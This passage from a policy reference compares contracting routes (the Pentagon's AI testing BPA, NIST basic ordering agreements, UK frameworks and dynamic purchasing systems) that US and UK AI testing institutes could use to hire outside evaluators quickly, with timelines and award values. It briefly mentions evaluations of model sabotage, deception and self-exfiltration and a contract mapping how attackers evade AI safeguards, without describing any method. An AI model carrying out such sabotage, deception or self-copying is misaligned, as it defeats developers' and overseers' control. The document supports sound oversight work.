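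A contractor can also sign up specialists as subcontractors before any order exists. Noblis, a technology contractor on the Defense Department's AI testing BPA, named i3 and the AI security company CalypsoAI as teammates in its *JAIC Factsheet* (2023). This arrangement could work for model testing if the contractor and subcontractor settle rates, confidentiality and conflicts of interest in advance. If they start negotiating after the model arrives, the delay only moves from the institute's contracting office to the contractor's. The developer also has to trust another company with information about its unreleased model.

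### The Defense Department's AI testing agreement

On February 11, 2021, the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then its main office for AI, asked for proposals for testing BPAs. It expected to award 15 to 25 agreements that July, each with a five-year ordering period (Edwards, 2021). An Army contracting office at Rock Island, Illinois, ran the competition.

The contract was meant to help the military adopt AI. Jane Pinelis, JAIC's head of testing, said it would connect companies with useful technology to the military units that needed it, according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence*. The service was also meant for the rest of the government.

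The competition took much longer than planned. JAIC moved the deadline for proposals from March 5 to March 12, and in November it was still reviewing them and had postponed the award to December, according to HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Test and Evaluation Blanket Purchase Agreement* (2021). The ordering period began on January 27, 2022, 350 days after the request. In February, JAIC announced agreements with 79 vendors, more than three times the maximum it had planned. Of these vendors, 44 were small businesses.

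JAIC soon became part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which took over the BPA. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement Ordering Guide* (2022) sets a total ceiling of $249,548,124 and a limit of $15 million per order. CDAO charges agencies no fee. The guide cites the simplified acquisition rules rather than the schedule rules, which suggests that the BPA is not based on GSA contracts.

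### How long an order would take

An agency outside the Defense Department must first send CDAO a draft order request and work statement so CDAO can check that the job is within the BPA's scope. CDAO promises an answer within four to five business days. The agency then sends its request to all 79 vendors and evaluates their proposals. CDAO recommends giving vendors ten calendar days to reply, but the agency can adjust this for the job's size and complexity.

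If CAISI started on the day it received a model, the scope check could take until day 7 and collecting proposals until day 17. That would leave 13 days of a 30-day window to evaluate the proposals, award the order and do all the testing. Doing the scope check beforehand would save a week. But if even a quarter of the vendors replied, CAISI would have about 20 proposals to read.

CDAO's own undated flyer, *Test and Evaluation Services*, gives a longer estimate of less than 90 days in total for an order. That limit is three times the 30-day window, though it may be quick for a military software project. As with task orders, the ordering guide lets an agency skip the competition for urgency and a few other reasons. Going to one vendor would save at least the ten days allowed for proposals.

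Protest rights are less clear here than under a schedule BPA. The guide repeats the 2022 minimum values for protesting a task order, $25 million for the Defense Department and $10 million for civilian agencies. If these minimums apply, a losing vendor could almost never protest a Defense Department order to GAO, because no order can exceed $15 million. But Congress wrote them for orders under IDIQ contracts, and it is doubtful that they cover this kind of BPA.

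### What agencies have bought

The public record contains no confirmed order under the BPA. HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)* shows no spending, but it also doesn't link to any of the 79 agreements, so the zero could reflect missing data. HigherGov's records for individual vendors are better evidence. *W52P1J22A0073*, last modified in April 2025, shows no orders for Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing for AI models. *W52P1J22A0016* shows none for another vendor, Business Computers Management Consulting Group. The other 77 agreements may have had orders.

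At least one agency has prepared to place an order. In late 2025, the Army office at Rock Island announced a competition open only to the BPA's vendors, with responses due by December 3, according to Sweetspot's *Presolicitation Notice*. The job was mainly to modernize the Pentagon's data systems for buying equipment, with testing as one part. Neither the value of any resulting order nor the time it took is public.

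CDAO may have more data on how long awards take. Its ordering guide requires agencies to report each award on a form that includes the time from approved request to award. Publishing those forms would show how quickly agencies make awards under the BPA, or that they have made none.

The Pentagon needed AI testing despite the lack of orders under the BPA. MORSECORP, which has a place on the BPA, won a separate $44.9 million Army contract for AI testing, according to Defense Daily. In February 2024, CDAO hired Scale AI for a year to develop ways of testing large language models, as DefenseScoop (2024) reported. CDAO probably used a different contract, since HigherGov shows no orders under Scale AI's BPA agreement. ExecutiveGov described a later project, Mystic Depot, to build a system for evaluating newly released models on military tasks. Although the BPA was available, the Pentagon sought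 proposals for the project through a commercial solutions opening, a competition for innovative commercial products.

Buyers' reasons for going elsewhere aren't public. One likely reason is that the BPA saves them little work. An agency still has to write a full request, contact 79 companies and evaluate their proposals, which is close to holding a new competition.

### Whether it could cover frontier models

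The BPA's scope is broad enough for some dangerous-capability tests. CDAO's flyer lists building test software, preparing data sets, analyzing model outputs, and testing algorithms and whole systems. Running a new model on a practice computer network would fit easily under these headings, and an uplift study might fit under the human factors category. Orders can include classified work.

Tests of chemical and biological capabilities are harder to fit under the agreement. None of the listed services mentions these fields, or misuse of any kind. Vendors can propose only the types of staff listed in the agreement, and only the Army office at Rock Island can add a new type, by formally modifying the agreement. CDAO might accept expert grading of a model's chemistry answers as analysis of model outputs, but CAISI would need to settle this before a model arrived.

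The choice of vendors is a further problem. Sweetspot's *CDAO AI Test and Evaluation (T&E) Blanket Purchase Agreement* lists Booz Allen Hamilton, Lockheed Martin, IBM and Scale AI among them. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SecureBio aren't included, so CAISI could use the BPA to reach them only through one of the 79 vendors. JAIC collected the proposals in March 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The BPA has a procedure for admitting new vendors, but CDAO decided not to open it in fiscal year 2025, according to Tradewinds' *Test and Evaluation (T&E) Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)*.

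There is no public evidence that CAISI has used the BPA. In September 2025, when the BPA was open to it, NIST ordered cybersecurity evaluations from Analygence under its own IDIQ contract, which required it to notify three firms rather than the 79 on the BPA. CAISI also has a March 2026 agreement with GSA, which NIST describes as help with evaluating AI tools on USAi, a platform for federal agencies, but the agreement doesn't provide a way to hire evaluators.

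The BPA's ordering period ends on January 26, 2027, so unless CDAO renews it, an agency that receives a model in February 2027 will not be able to place a new order under it. CDAO planned to consider renewal during the final year but has not publicly named a successor. It had been planning a much larger AI contract, worth up to $15 billion over ten years, that would have opened its main data platform, Advana, to more companies, but the Pentagon canceled the draft solicitation in July 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon halts $15B Advana recompete draft solicitation* (2025).

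## Basic ordering agreements and the US chemical and biological testing pool

In August 2025 NIST set up a pool of outside specialists to help CAISI test AI models for chemical and biological dangers. It signed basic ordering agreements (BOAs) with five organizations, including SecureBio, after a competition that took 134 days. A BOA fixes the terms of future orders but isn't a contract, and it doesn't excuse the agency from seeking competition when it places an order. NIST could therefore set up the pool fairly quickly, but it has more to do before testing can start when a model arrives. The public record shows only one order, for $331,800.

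### Terms without a commitment

Agencies use BOAs when they expect to buy a type of product or service repeatedly but can't yet specify the items, quantities or prices. Spare parts for equipment are a traditional example. The codified rule, FAR's *Basic ordering agreements* (2026), requires the agreement to describe the goods or services as specifically as practicable, explain how the two sides will work out prices, and list the offices that may place orders.

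A basic ordering agreement must also specify when an order becomes binding. This can be when the agency issues the order, when the supplier accepts it, or when a set number of days pass without the supplier rejecting it. If the supplier had five days to reject an order, CAISI might not know for five days whether it had an evaluator, which could matter in a short access window.

The agency may not promise or imply in a BOA that it will buy anything, so there is no guaranteed minimum. The supplier normally has no obligation either until an order binds it. Unlike a firm with an IDIQ contract, a BOA holder can decline an order if its virologists are all busy.

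A BOA is easier to set up than an IDIQ contract because it involves so little commitment. Before signing an IDIQ contract, the contracting officer has to set a minimum and a maximum and find money for the minimum. The officer needs only a method of pricing for a BOA and can set the actual prices later. NIST's BOA pool was open for orders 118 days after the solicitation, compared with 279 days for CAPSS, NIST's cybersecurity contract. Some of that difference must come from size, since CAPSS has a ceiling of $125 million and the BOA pool has one of $3 million. NIST also ran the BOA competition under simplified acquisition procedures.

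### Competition for each order

Before placing an order under a BOA, the contracting officer must obtain competition under the general rules in Part 6 of the FAR. The original competition for the pool doesn't satisfy this requirement. If the officer wants to skip competition, the justification needs the same approvals as it would for a separate contract.

The officer also can't use a BOA to restrict competition, and must make sure that it doesn't disadvantage bidders who don't have one. Suppose CAISI needs someone to grade a model's answers on toxicology, and a laboratory outside the pool hears about the job. Under an IDIQ contract, the officer could ignore the laboratory, because only the contract holders compete for orders. Under a BOA, if the order went through full and open competition, the officer would have to let the laboratory bid. The laboratory would need an active registration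 in the government's supplier database, and NIST has warned bidders that registering can take several weeks. In a 30-day window, only outsiders who had already registered would have a realistic chance.

The contracting officer must also publish an advance notice of the purchase, and allow the required time for responses, if the government's publicity rules call for one. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 16 crosswalk*, a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows that the overhaul kept the competition and publicity requirements but dropped the annual review of each agreement.

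Small orders are easier because Part 6 exempts purchases made under simplified acquisition. The officer must still seek as much competition as practicable, but for a small job this can mean asking a few suppliers for quotations. The grounds for approaching a single supplier are the same as for BPAs outside the GSA schedule. NIST can also use simplified procedures for larger commercial orders, but above $350,000 it must formally justify a sole-source order.

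A month's work by a few biologists should cost less than $350,000. CAISI could probably send a short description to the five holders, ask for replies within three days, and choose one. But most of that speed would come from the small size of the order, since the officer could ask the same five organizations for quotations without a BOA. The agreement saves time negotiating terms, such as how to calculate the price and when the order binds the supplier. It saves more time with a specialist that rarely works for the government than with a company like Deloitte.

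A losing bidder also has more scope to protest than under an IDIQ contract. Each BOA order is a new contract rather than a task order, so a firm could probably protest even a small one at the Government Accountability Office.

### Starting before the price is final

The contracting officer normally can't let a supplier start work on a BOA order until the two have agreed a price. This could make open-ended probing hard to price, since nobody knows in advance how many days experts will need to investigate a strange set of answers.

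As an exception, work can start before the price is settled if the order has a ceiling price that limits what the government can owe and the BOA has an adequate procedure for settling the price early in the job. CAISI could, for example, sign an order capped at $60,000 on Monday, have two toxicologists start that afternoon, and agree the final price by Friday. The officer can't wait until the work is over to price the whole order.

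Without such a procedure in the BOA, the officer can use the exception only if the need is compelling and unusually urgent, meaning that the government would suffer serious injury, financial or otherwise, by waiting for a price. CAISI would find that hard to show for a routine model release, so it is much safer to write the pricing procedure into the agreement beforehand.

NIST's public notices don't describe the ordering clause in its basic ordering agreements, so they don't show whether NIST must contact all five holders for each order, how long holders have to reply, or whether work can start under a ceiling price. Those details would be in the request for quotation and its four amendments, which NIST issued as separate documents.

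### How NIST set up the pool

NIST started its market research in autumn 2024 and took replies until November 13. According to BidNet Direct, it was looking for organizations that could do at least one of several jobs, including writing question sets, probing models for dangerous knowledge, running uplift studies in laboratories with harmless stand-in tasks, and evaluating models before and after release. Respondents needed experience assessing the chemical or biological capabilities of frontier models. Experience assessing AI products for buyers in healthcare or drug development didn't count.

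The formal competition began the following April with a notice titled *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities of AI Models* (NIST, 2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since first notice |
|---|---|---|
| April 2 | NIST announces the coming competition | 0 |
| April 22 | The solicitation is available by this date | 20 |
| May 9 | First deadline for quotations | 37 |
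| May 29 | Fourth amendment, with a new deadline | 57 |
| June 17 | Final deadline for quotations | 76 |
| August 14 | NIST awards the five agreements | 134 |
| August 18 | The ordering period begins | 138 |
| October 17 | SecureBio's order takes effect | 198 |

NIST issued the first three amendments by May 6 to answer bidders' questions, of which there were at least 19. The fourth, issued on May 29, was more disruptive because it came 20 days after the deadline and changed the statement of work and the instructions for quotations. It also named a new contact and gave bidders until June 17. NIST made the awards 58 days after that new deadline. If it had kept the original deadline and taken the same 58 days, it would have finished on July 6, after 95 days.

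NIST also needed extra approvals to spend the money, from within both the Commerce Department and NIST itself, under President Trump's Executive Order 14222, which set up a cost-cutting program under the Department of Government Efficiency. NIST didn't have all the approvals when the competition began, and it warned bidders that it couldn't make an award without them and might cancel the competition without paying their costs. It repeated the warning on May 29. The date of the last approval isn't public, so it's unclear how much of the 58 days NIST spent evaluating quotations and how much it spent waiting for approval.

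Based on this episode, an institute planning a new pool should start at least five months before it expects to need anyone from it, even with simplified procedures and no minimum to fund. It should start earlier if it still has market research to do. NIST awarded the agreements 274 days after the deadline for replies to its 2024 notice.

### The five holders

NIST chose Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. The mix is broader than on CAPSS, a small-business contract that a large nonprofit research organization like Battelle or a very large consultancy like Deloitte could not have joined. NIST can order from SecureBio directly, whereas under the Defense Department's testing agreement CAISI could order from it only through another vendor.

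Signature Science (2025), a scientific consulting firm in Texas, says its chemical and biological threat experts pose as malicious users, check the model's answers for accuracy, and flag information that would be hard to find elsewhere. It also runs uplift studies in which novices do laboratory work. The expert probing could fit into a few weeks of access, but a laboratory study would be much harder to fit unless the firm had recruited the novices and prepared the experiments before it got access to the model.

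It is less certain how much of this the BOAs allow. NIST's 2024 notice explicitly included pre-release evaluations, but it was only market research, and the competition's title refers to developing evaluations rather than running them. In the solicitation notice, NIST described the work as providing or developing resources for "various aspects" of assessing models, as needed. Signature Science understood that to include pre-deployment testing. CAISI would be wise to confirm this interpretation with the contracting officer in advance, since an order can only be for services the agreement covers.

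### A shared ceiling of $3 million

NIST announced all five awards in one notice, which gave $3 million as the "Total Agreement Ceiling Value". Signature Science likewise wrote that CAISI would issue task orders under a $3 million ceiling. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, lists the full $3 million against SecureBio's agreement alone. That would be consistent with separate ceilings adding up to $15 million, but it could also be the shared figure copied into each holder's record. The word "total" in NIST's notice makes a shared ceiling more likely.

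If the $3 million ceiling is shared, the pool is small. The agreements run for one year with four optional one-year extensions, so the ceiling averages $600,000 a year over the full five years. At the roughly $13,400 per person per month that NIST agreed to pay Analygence for cybersecurity evaluations, that would pay for fewer than four full-time people, and experts in chemical and biological weapons may well charge more. The ceiling would allow nine orders the size of SecureBio's over five years, so CAISI couldn't place one for each major model. It could afford many more if it limited each order to a few weeks of expert grading.

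The agreements guarantee no minimum amount of work, and five organizations may share work that would occupy fewer than four people. None of them therefore has much reason to keep a biologist available for CAISI.

### SecureBio's order

Federal Compass lists one order under SecureBio's agreement, with $331,800 committed and an effective date of October 17, 2025. This was 64 days after NIST awarded the BOAs.

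The date of NIST's request for quotations isn't public, so the ordering step could have taken a few days or most of the 64 days. CAISI may have had nothing to order in August, or it may have asked for quotations in September and taken a month to choose. The order's number belongs to the fiscal year that began on October 1, but NIST could have started the process before then.

The order also came 338 days after the deadline for replies to the 2024 market research. For the CAPSS cybersecurity order to Analygence, the equivalent wait was apparently 213 days. NIST had to set up a new pool for chemical and biological testing, while it could place the Analygence order under a contract that had existed since 2023. A BOA may be quicker to set up than an IDIQ contract, but an agency that already has a suitable IDIQ contract can skip this step.

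The federal record doesn't describe what NIST bought from SecureBio, but the company's statements suggest it was test development. When SecureBio (2026) announced later work for the European Commission, it called the work its second major government contract for biological threat evaluations, after the one from CAISI. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) wrote in *SecureBio AI*, a review of the group's work in 2025, that the group had concentrated on building tools to measure whether a model meaningfully expands harmful biological capabilities, rather than just whether it knows biology. The amount also fits test development, because at Analygence's rate it would pay for about 25 person-months, which is a lot for testing a single model within a month.

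The size of the order also affects how much competition NIST had to seek. The simplified acquisition threshold had risen from $250,000 to $350,000 on October 1, about two and a half weeks before the order. If $331,800 was the order's full value, it was above the old threshold but below the new one, so NIST could have used the looser rules for choosing a supplier. It isn't public whether NIST asked the other four holders for quotations.

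There is no public sign of orders to the other holders. When Signature Science announced its agreement, four days after SecureBio's order took effect, it said CAISI would issue task orders in the future. The lack of later announcements is weak evidence that no orders followed, since a company doesn't have to announce each one.

The first ordering year ended on August 17, 2026. NIST could extend the agreements a year at a time, until August 2030 at the latest, but no public notice shows whether it did. Agencies don't necessarily announce such extensions, so the pool may well still be open. If NIST let it lapse, CAISI lost the ability to order from it 17 days before the date on the system card for GPT-6 Astra.

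### Tests of software engineering and AI research

On March 5, 2025, NIST (2025) published a similar market-research notice for tests of how well models can write software and carry out AI research, and gave firms ten days to respond. NIST wanted much the same products as in its January notice on cybersecurity, such as benchmarks and scoring systems. The tests would cover ordinary programming, generating and testing ideas for new AI models, and managing large training runs. They would also cover sabotage, deception, and a model copying itself out of the developer's control.

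As with the chemical and biological work, respondents needed experience with frontier models, but they could offer just one of the listed services. A small research group that specialized in measuring AI research skills could therefore have applied.

No public solicitation or award appears to have come from this notice. The closest thing to a successor is NIST's *Sources Sought Notice for Dataset Generation, Annotation, and Translation for AI systems* (2025), which appeared 202 days later, on September 23. Its long list of subjects included software engineering, AI research, cybersecurity, fraud and biology. NIST planned to specify the size and content of each dataset by task order, so it was evidently considering some kind of umbrella agreement. It was considering one contractor or several, according to Washington Technology's *NIST seeks contractors to build AI testing datasets for security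 and safety* (2025). NIST had issued no solicitation at that point, and no document connects the September notice to the March one.

The September notice was also a poor fit for specialist evaluators. NIST asked for firms that could provide all of the services it described, including translation between any two languages on its list, such as Yoruba and Korean. A large data-labeling company might manage that, but a group that builds tests of AI research would need a partner. NIST also asked respondents to name any existing contracts through which it could buy the services, which might have let it avoid setting up another agreement.

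## UK framework agreements, dynamic purchasing and call-off contracts

British law allows a department to place an order within days, without a new competition, if it already has a framework agreement that provides for this. In January 2025 AISI announced plans for its own framework, worth £19.5 million over three years, but there is no public sign that it invited bids. It has continued to buy outside work through dynamic purchasing systems, which are open lists of suppliers that require a competition for every order. In four such purchases with known dates, work started between 12 and 56 days after bids closed.

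### What a framework must contain

The *Procurement Act 2023* took effect on February 24, 2025. It defines a framework as a contract between a public authority and one or more suppliers, under which the authority can later award them further contracts. A UK framework is therefore a contract, unlike an American basic ordering agreement. The UK government's *Guidance* (2024) on frameworks notes that most don't commit the authority to buying anything, though some may.

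The authority must describe the services in the framework, give a price or a way of calculating one, and estimate the total value. It must also list who may place orders and say how long the framework will last. The total value of orders can't exceed the estimate, so an institute that estimates too low must amend the framework before it can order more.

The framework must also set out how the authority will choose a supplier for each order. This requirement matters most for speed, because the authority has to follow the method it wrote down. If AISI signed a framework requiring a competition for every job, it couldn't switch to a quicker method when a model arrived.

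### Orders without a competition

The authority must normally hold a mini-competition (a "competitive selection process" in the Act) among the framework's suppliers for each call-off contract. It can award a call-off contract directly in two situations, and the simpler is when the framework has only one supplier. This has the same advantages and drawbacks as ordering under a single-award IDIQ contract.

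If a framework has several suppliers, the authority can award an order directly only if the framework contains the core terms of future orders and an "objective mechanism" for choosing between suppliers. Core terms include the pricing method, warranties and termination rights. In the guidance's two examples of a mechanism, orders rotate among suppliers, as at a taxi rank, or go to the supplier that scored highest in the original competition until that supplier reaches a cap, and then to the next highest.

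Crown Commercial Service ran the government's shared purchasing agreements until April 2026, when it became part of the new Government Commercial Agency (GCA). Its *Framework Schedule 7 (Call-Off Award Procedure)* (2025) sets out a taxi-rank procedure, which assigns each month to one supplier. The buyer writes down what it needs, looks up that month's supplier, checks that the law doesn't bar it from public contracts, and offers it the order. The supplier has two working days to answer unless the buyer sets a different deadline, and silence counts as a refusal. If the supplier refuses, the buyer makes the same offer to the following month's supplier.

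Suppose AISI had a framework like this and received a model on a Monday. If it made an offer that day, it would have an answer by Wednesday and could sign the order on Thursday. If the first two suppliers each took two working days to refuse, the third would have until the following Tuesday to answer, eight days after the model arrived. AISI could shorten the process by asking for answers within a day.

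The procedure has a limit of £100,000 per order. That would have covered SaferAI's £63,543 review of AISI's risk assessment methods. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) records that contract with SaferAI, a Paris organization, as a direct award outside any framework. The limit would have excluded most of AISI's other known contracts. But Crown Commercial Service chose the limit for that framework, and the Act doesn't require one, so AISI could set it higher.

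A testing institute would also need to adapt the simple rotation, which could otherwise send a toxicology job to a cybersecurity company, or a test of an OpenAI model to a firm that also works for OpenAI. The institute could divide the framework into lots, with separate rotations for cybersecurity and for chemistry and biology. It could probably also include a rule for skipping any supplier with a conflict of interest, provided the rule was specific enough that officials couldn't use it to pick a favorite.

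### Mini-competitions under a framework

A mini-competition can be short too. The Act sets no minimum time for suppliers to prepare their proposals. Crown Commercial Service's schedule requires the buyer to invite every eligible supplier and to set a deadline that reflects how complex the job is. For a two-week test with four suppliers on the framework, three or four working days might be enough.

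The authority can judge proposals only on criteria it used when it awarded the framework, although it can refine them. AISI would therefore have to think about future tests when it wrote the original criteria. For example, if it had scored suppliers only on research quality and price, it couldn't later add a separate score for how soon each one could start.

A contracting authority can also set conditions that the winner must meet, such as relevant experience, but these must be proportionate to the job and can't require the supplier to have already worked for a particular authority. For example, AISI could ask for experience in testing language models for dangerous capabilities, but not for experience gained at AISI.

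AISI could also save time by holding a mini-competition before it has a model. In the schedule's simplest form of mini-competition, suppliers' bids stay open for 90 working days unless the invitation specifies another period, so AISI could hold the competition in May and accept the winning bid when a model arrived in August. This would move the slowest step outside the access window. However, AISI would have to describe the work without knowing the model, and the experts named in the bid might have taken other jobs by August. Suppliers might also be reluctant to prepare bids, because AISI could decide not to accept any.

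### Notices and standstill

The authority doesn't have to advertise a call-off publicly before choosing a supplier, but it must publish a contract award notice before signing the order. GCA's *Procurement Act 2023 notices* adds that a second notice, with details of the contract, is due within 30 days of signing. Neither notice has to delay the start of work, since the authority can publish the first one and sign on the same day.

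A standstill is a pause between announcing the winner and signing the contract, which gives losing bidders time to challenge the decision. The Act doesn't require one for call-offs, but an authority can choose to hold one. GCA describes standstills in general as lasting eight working days. That would take more than a third of the working days in a 30-day access window, so an institute would want to avoid a standstill for urgent tests.

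GCA tells buyers that a supplier should start only once both sides have signed the call-off contract, whereas an American officer can sometimes order by telephone and confirm in writing later. A British institute should therefore have an order form ready with only the model, the dates and the amount of work left blank.

The award notice could also compromise confidentiality by revealing that AISI had hired, say, a team of virologists shortly before a major release. AISI could describe the work in general terms, as it has in its existing notices. No notice is required for orders too small to count as public contracts under the Act, or for defense and security contracts under a framework limited to such contracts.

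A direct award outside any framework takes longer in principle, because the authority must have a legal ground for it and publish a transparency notice at least eight days before the award. It can still be fairly quick. In June 2026, DSIT published an award notice six days after the transparency notice when it kept a security contractor working at AISI (DSIT, 2026).

### Maximum length and open frameworks

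An ordinary framework can last up to four years, and a defense and security framework up to eight. An authority can exceed these limits if the nature of the services requires it, but it has to give its reasons in the notice that starts the process. Individual orders can continue after the framework has expired.

An AI testing specialist founded a year after the competition for a four-year framework would have to wait up to three years to join, or work as a subcontractor. The Act introduced the open framework to deal with this sort of problem. An open framework is a series of frameworks on substantially the same terms, and new suppliers can join whenever the authority starts the next one. The authority must reopen it at least once in the first three years and at least every five years after that, but may do so more often, even annually. The whole series can last up to eight years.

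Existing suppliers can stay on without competing again if the authority sets no limit on the number of suppliers. If it does set a limit, they must submit a new bid or let the authority reassess an old one. An annual reopening with no limit would let AISI add evaluators without losing the ones it had. But with 30 suppliers instead of five, mini-competitions would take longer, and each supplier in a rotation would rarely get an order.

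An authority that sets up an open framework has to reopen it, whereas the American counterpart, the on-ramp, is usually optional for the agency. The authority also has to create the open framework through a competition, not a direct award, and suppliers normally get at least 25 days to bid.

### Dynamic purchasing systems and dynamic markets

A dynamic purchasing system is a list that any qualified supplier can join at any time. When a buyer has a job, it invites bids from everyone on the list who offers that kind of service. The Act replaces these systems with dynamic markets, which work in much the same way, but existing systems continue under the Public Contracts Regulations 2015.

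According to the official *Guidance* on dynamic markets, updated in July 2026, buyers can use a dynamic market for almost anything, whereas they could use the older systems only for common purchases generally available on the market. Testing unreleased AI models is not a common purchase, so the new rules suit it better. The buyer must now also publish a tender notice for each competition. If a supplier outside the market responds with a bid, the buyer must normally consider its application to join before rejecting the bid. A small evaluator could therefore wait for a suitable job before applying to join.

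The differences that matter for a short access window are these.

| | Framework under the 2023 Act | Dynamic purchasing system under the 2015 rules | Dynamic market under the 2023 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When new suppliers can join | When an open framework reopens | At any time | At any time |
| Order without a competition | Yes, with a single supplier or an objective mechanism | No | No |
| Who receives the invitation to bid | Eligible suppliers on the framework | Suppliers on the list that match the buyer's needs | Anyone, through a public notice |
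| Minimum time for bids | None | 10 days | Normally 10 days |
| Compulsory standstill | No | No | No |

Only a framework permits an order within a few days. In a dynamic market, collecting bids normally takes at least ten days, and the buyer then has to evaluate them. The buyer and its shortlisted suppliers can agree on a shorter period, but one slow bidder could refuse. GCA's *How to buy through a dynamic market* says a simple procurement can be "started within 10 days", which would be optimistic as an estimate of the whole process.

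A buyer can award a contract directly to a company that belongs to a dynamic market. The buyer needs the same legal grounds and notices as for any other direct award, so the company's membership saves no time.

### AISI's planned framework

DSIT's notice *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (January 15, 2025) describes AISI's plan to create a framework with several suppliers for "Frontier AI Research Services". The estimated value was £19.5 million over three years, including any extensions, or an average of £6.5 million a year.

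The planned scope fits the work described earlier in this reference closely. AISI wanted suppliers of model evaluations, research, testing, code and human studies. It listed nine areas:

- chemistry and biology
- cyber misuse
- red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and safeguards
- criminal misuse and criminology
- persuasion and deception
- wider effects on society
- autonomous systems
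- supplying participants for surveys
- research on models that handle images and sound

AISI excluded companies that deploy, integrate or license AI products, because it already had other ways to buy from them. The services would involve holding sensitive government material, and bidders would have to show that they met Cyber Essentials, a government-backed standard for basic computer security. Checking this when suppliers joined would have reduced the work needed for each order.

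AISI invited interested companies to an online meeting on February 6, where it planned to present the framework and ask for suggestions. It expected to publish the tender notice on May 1. It had not said how it would choose suppliers for individual orders, so it isn't clear whether the framework would have allowed orders without a mini-competition. It also had not said whether this would be an open framework. An ordinary three-year framework awarded in late 2025 would have kept newer evaluators out until late 2028.

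No tender notice or award appears to have followed. Slow publication is an unlikely explanation, since DSIT would have had to publish a tender notice to attract bids. DSIT could have dropped the plan without announcing it, because an authority must announce a cancellation only if it has already published a tender or transparency notice. It had also warned suppliers in January that it might not go ahead. The framework could still have continued under another title, but AISI's later purchases don't suggest that it did.

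### What AISI did instead

On March 19, 2025, six weeks after the supplier meeting, AISI held an industry day in Stratford, east London. The announcement, reproduced in *AI Security Institute*, an entry in Stotles' commercial database of public contracts, listed the skills AISI wanted. These included writing evaluations, running uplift studies, building cyber ranges, and drawing out a model's full abilities, for example through further training. AISI again excluded firms that sell AI deployment, integration or licensing.

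AISI was therefore still looking for the same kind of supplier, but it didn't mention the framework. It described the day as only a networking opportunity and made clear that attending would not put a company on any approved list. A company that impressed AISI in Stratford would still have had to win a competition or receive a direct award before doing any paid work.

AISI also began offering grants through its Challenge Fund, which DSIT (2025) announced on March 5. The fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project and closed to applications in August. Grants can support new testing methods, but they aren't a practical way to hire a particular expert the week a model arrives.

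For larger contracts, AISI kept using the government's dynamic purchasing system for AI (RM6200). Two months after the framework tender was due, it used RM6200 to sign a contract worth up to £5 million for cyber and autonomy research (DSIT, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, 2025). That contract covered two of the areas in the planned framework and may have made the framework less necessary. AISI used RM6200 again in December 2025 for a study of AI risks to critical infrastructure.

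AISI used RM6200 for a tender on chemical and biological benchmarks, according to Stotles' *AI Safety Institute* entry. But DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025) records an open competition, outside any supplier list, for a £950,000 contract on much the same subject. Deloitte won that contract in February 2025 against two other bidders. The £5 million contract under RM6200 attracted 18 bids, so using the purchasing system doesn't necessarily reduce the number of bids officials have to read.

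### How the AI purchasing system works

To buy through RM6200, an official selects filters that describe the job, and the system lists the suppliers that match all of them. The official must invite everyone on that list to bid. According to GCA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the list is valid for only two working days because new suppliers may join at any point. An official who exports the list and then takes longer than that to finish the job description has to produce a new one.

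Contracts Finder, the government website that publishes many of AISI's award notices, gives these purchases the standard label "a mini-competition or direct purchase", but GCA's instructions for RM6200 provide only for a competition.

The system's categories reflect its purpose, which is to serve departments that want to adopt AI. DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025), the order form for the infrastructure study, lists the filters DSIT chose, including "Virtual Assistants and Chatbots", "Blue Light" (the emergency services) and "Health". None of them describes research into AI risks. A specialist in dangerous-capability testing would have to register under categories like these to receive AISI's invitations, and so would many companies with no experience of such work.

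The order form also includes requirements that make sense for a six-month study but would slow a three-week test. Within the first 30 days, the supplier had to write plans for business continuity and for ending the contract. It also had to keep a risk register and arrange independent quality checks. Its first deliverable, a final project schedule, was due 25 days after the start date. AISI would need a much shorter form for urgent testing.

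Even after RAND Europe had won, DSIT guaranteed no volume of work in the order and could spend less than the £350,000 budget.

Crown Commercial Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* shows that officials extended RM6200 in November 2025, moving its expiry from November 2026 to February 23, 2029. AISI can therefore keep buying under the 2015 rules for more than two years without needing a dynamic market. The government has meanwhile closed DSIT and divided its responsibilities among three departments, according to the department's government web page, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. This shouldn't affect AISI's access to RM6200, which is open to the whole public sector.

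### How long AISI's call-offs took

AISI's award notices give the dates when bids closed and work started, but not the date when the competition opened. Bidding must stay open for at least ten days, so the shortest time each purchase could have taken is ten days plus the time between those two dates.

| Supplier and value | Bids closed | Contract awarded | Work started | Days from closing to start | Shortest possible total |
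|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, £298,630 | September 16, 2024 | October 16, 2024 | November 11, 2024 | 56 | 66 days |
| Smarter Society, £2.3 million | October 9, 2024 | October 21, 2024 | October 21, 2024 | 12 | 22 days |
| Capgemini, £1.875 million | November 12, 2024 | December 19, 2024 | December 19, 2024 | 37 | 47 days |
| RAND Europe, £348,959 | December 5, 2025 | December 19, 2025 | January 5, 2026 | 31 | 41 days |

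The RAND Europe order was placed under RM6200. The notices for the other three refer only to "a dynamic purchasing system", which was probably also RM6200.

Faculty, a British AI company, won the slowest of the four contracts. DSIT (2024) wanted a partner to map how attackers could get around the safeguards of selected commercial AI systems. DSIT published two notices for this contract on November 13, 2024. In the first, DSIT (2024) called the work the "Frontier AI Safeguards Threat Modelling Partnership", and it then replaced that notice with a fuller description. Both notices have the same tender number, price and dates, so they clearly describe a single contract. The copy on the tender-tracking site Bidstats, DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024), gives the official title.

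DSIT took 30 days to choose Faculty and another 26 to get the work started, for reasons that aren't public. There was no model release to meet, but the delay still left Faculty less time, because the contract ended on March 31, 2025, the last day of the government's financial year. Faculty had 140 days, and would have had 184 if it had started 12 days after bids closed, as Smarter Society did.

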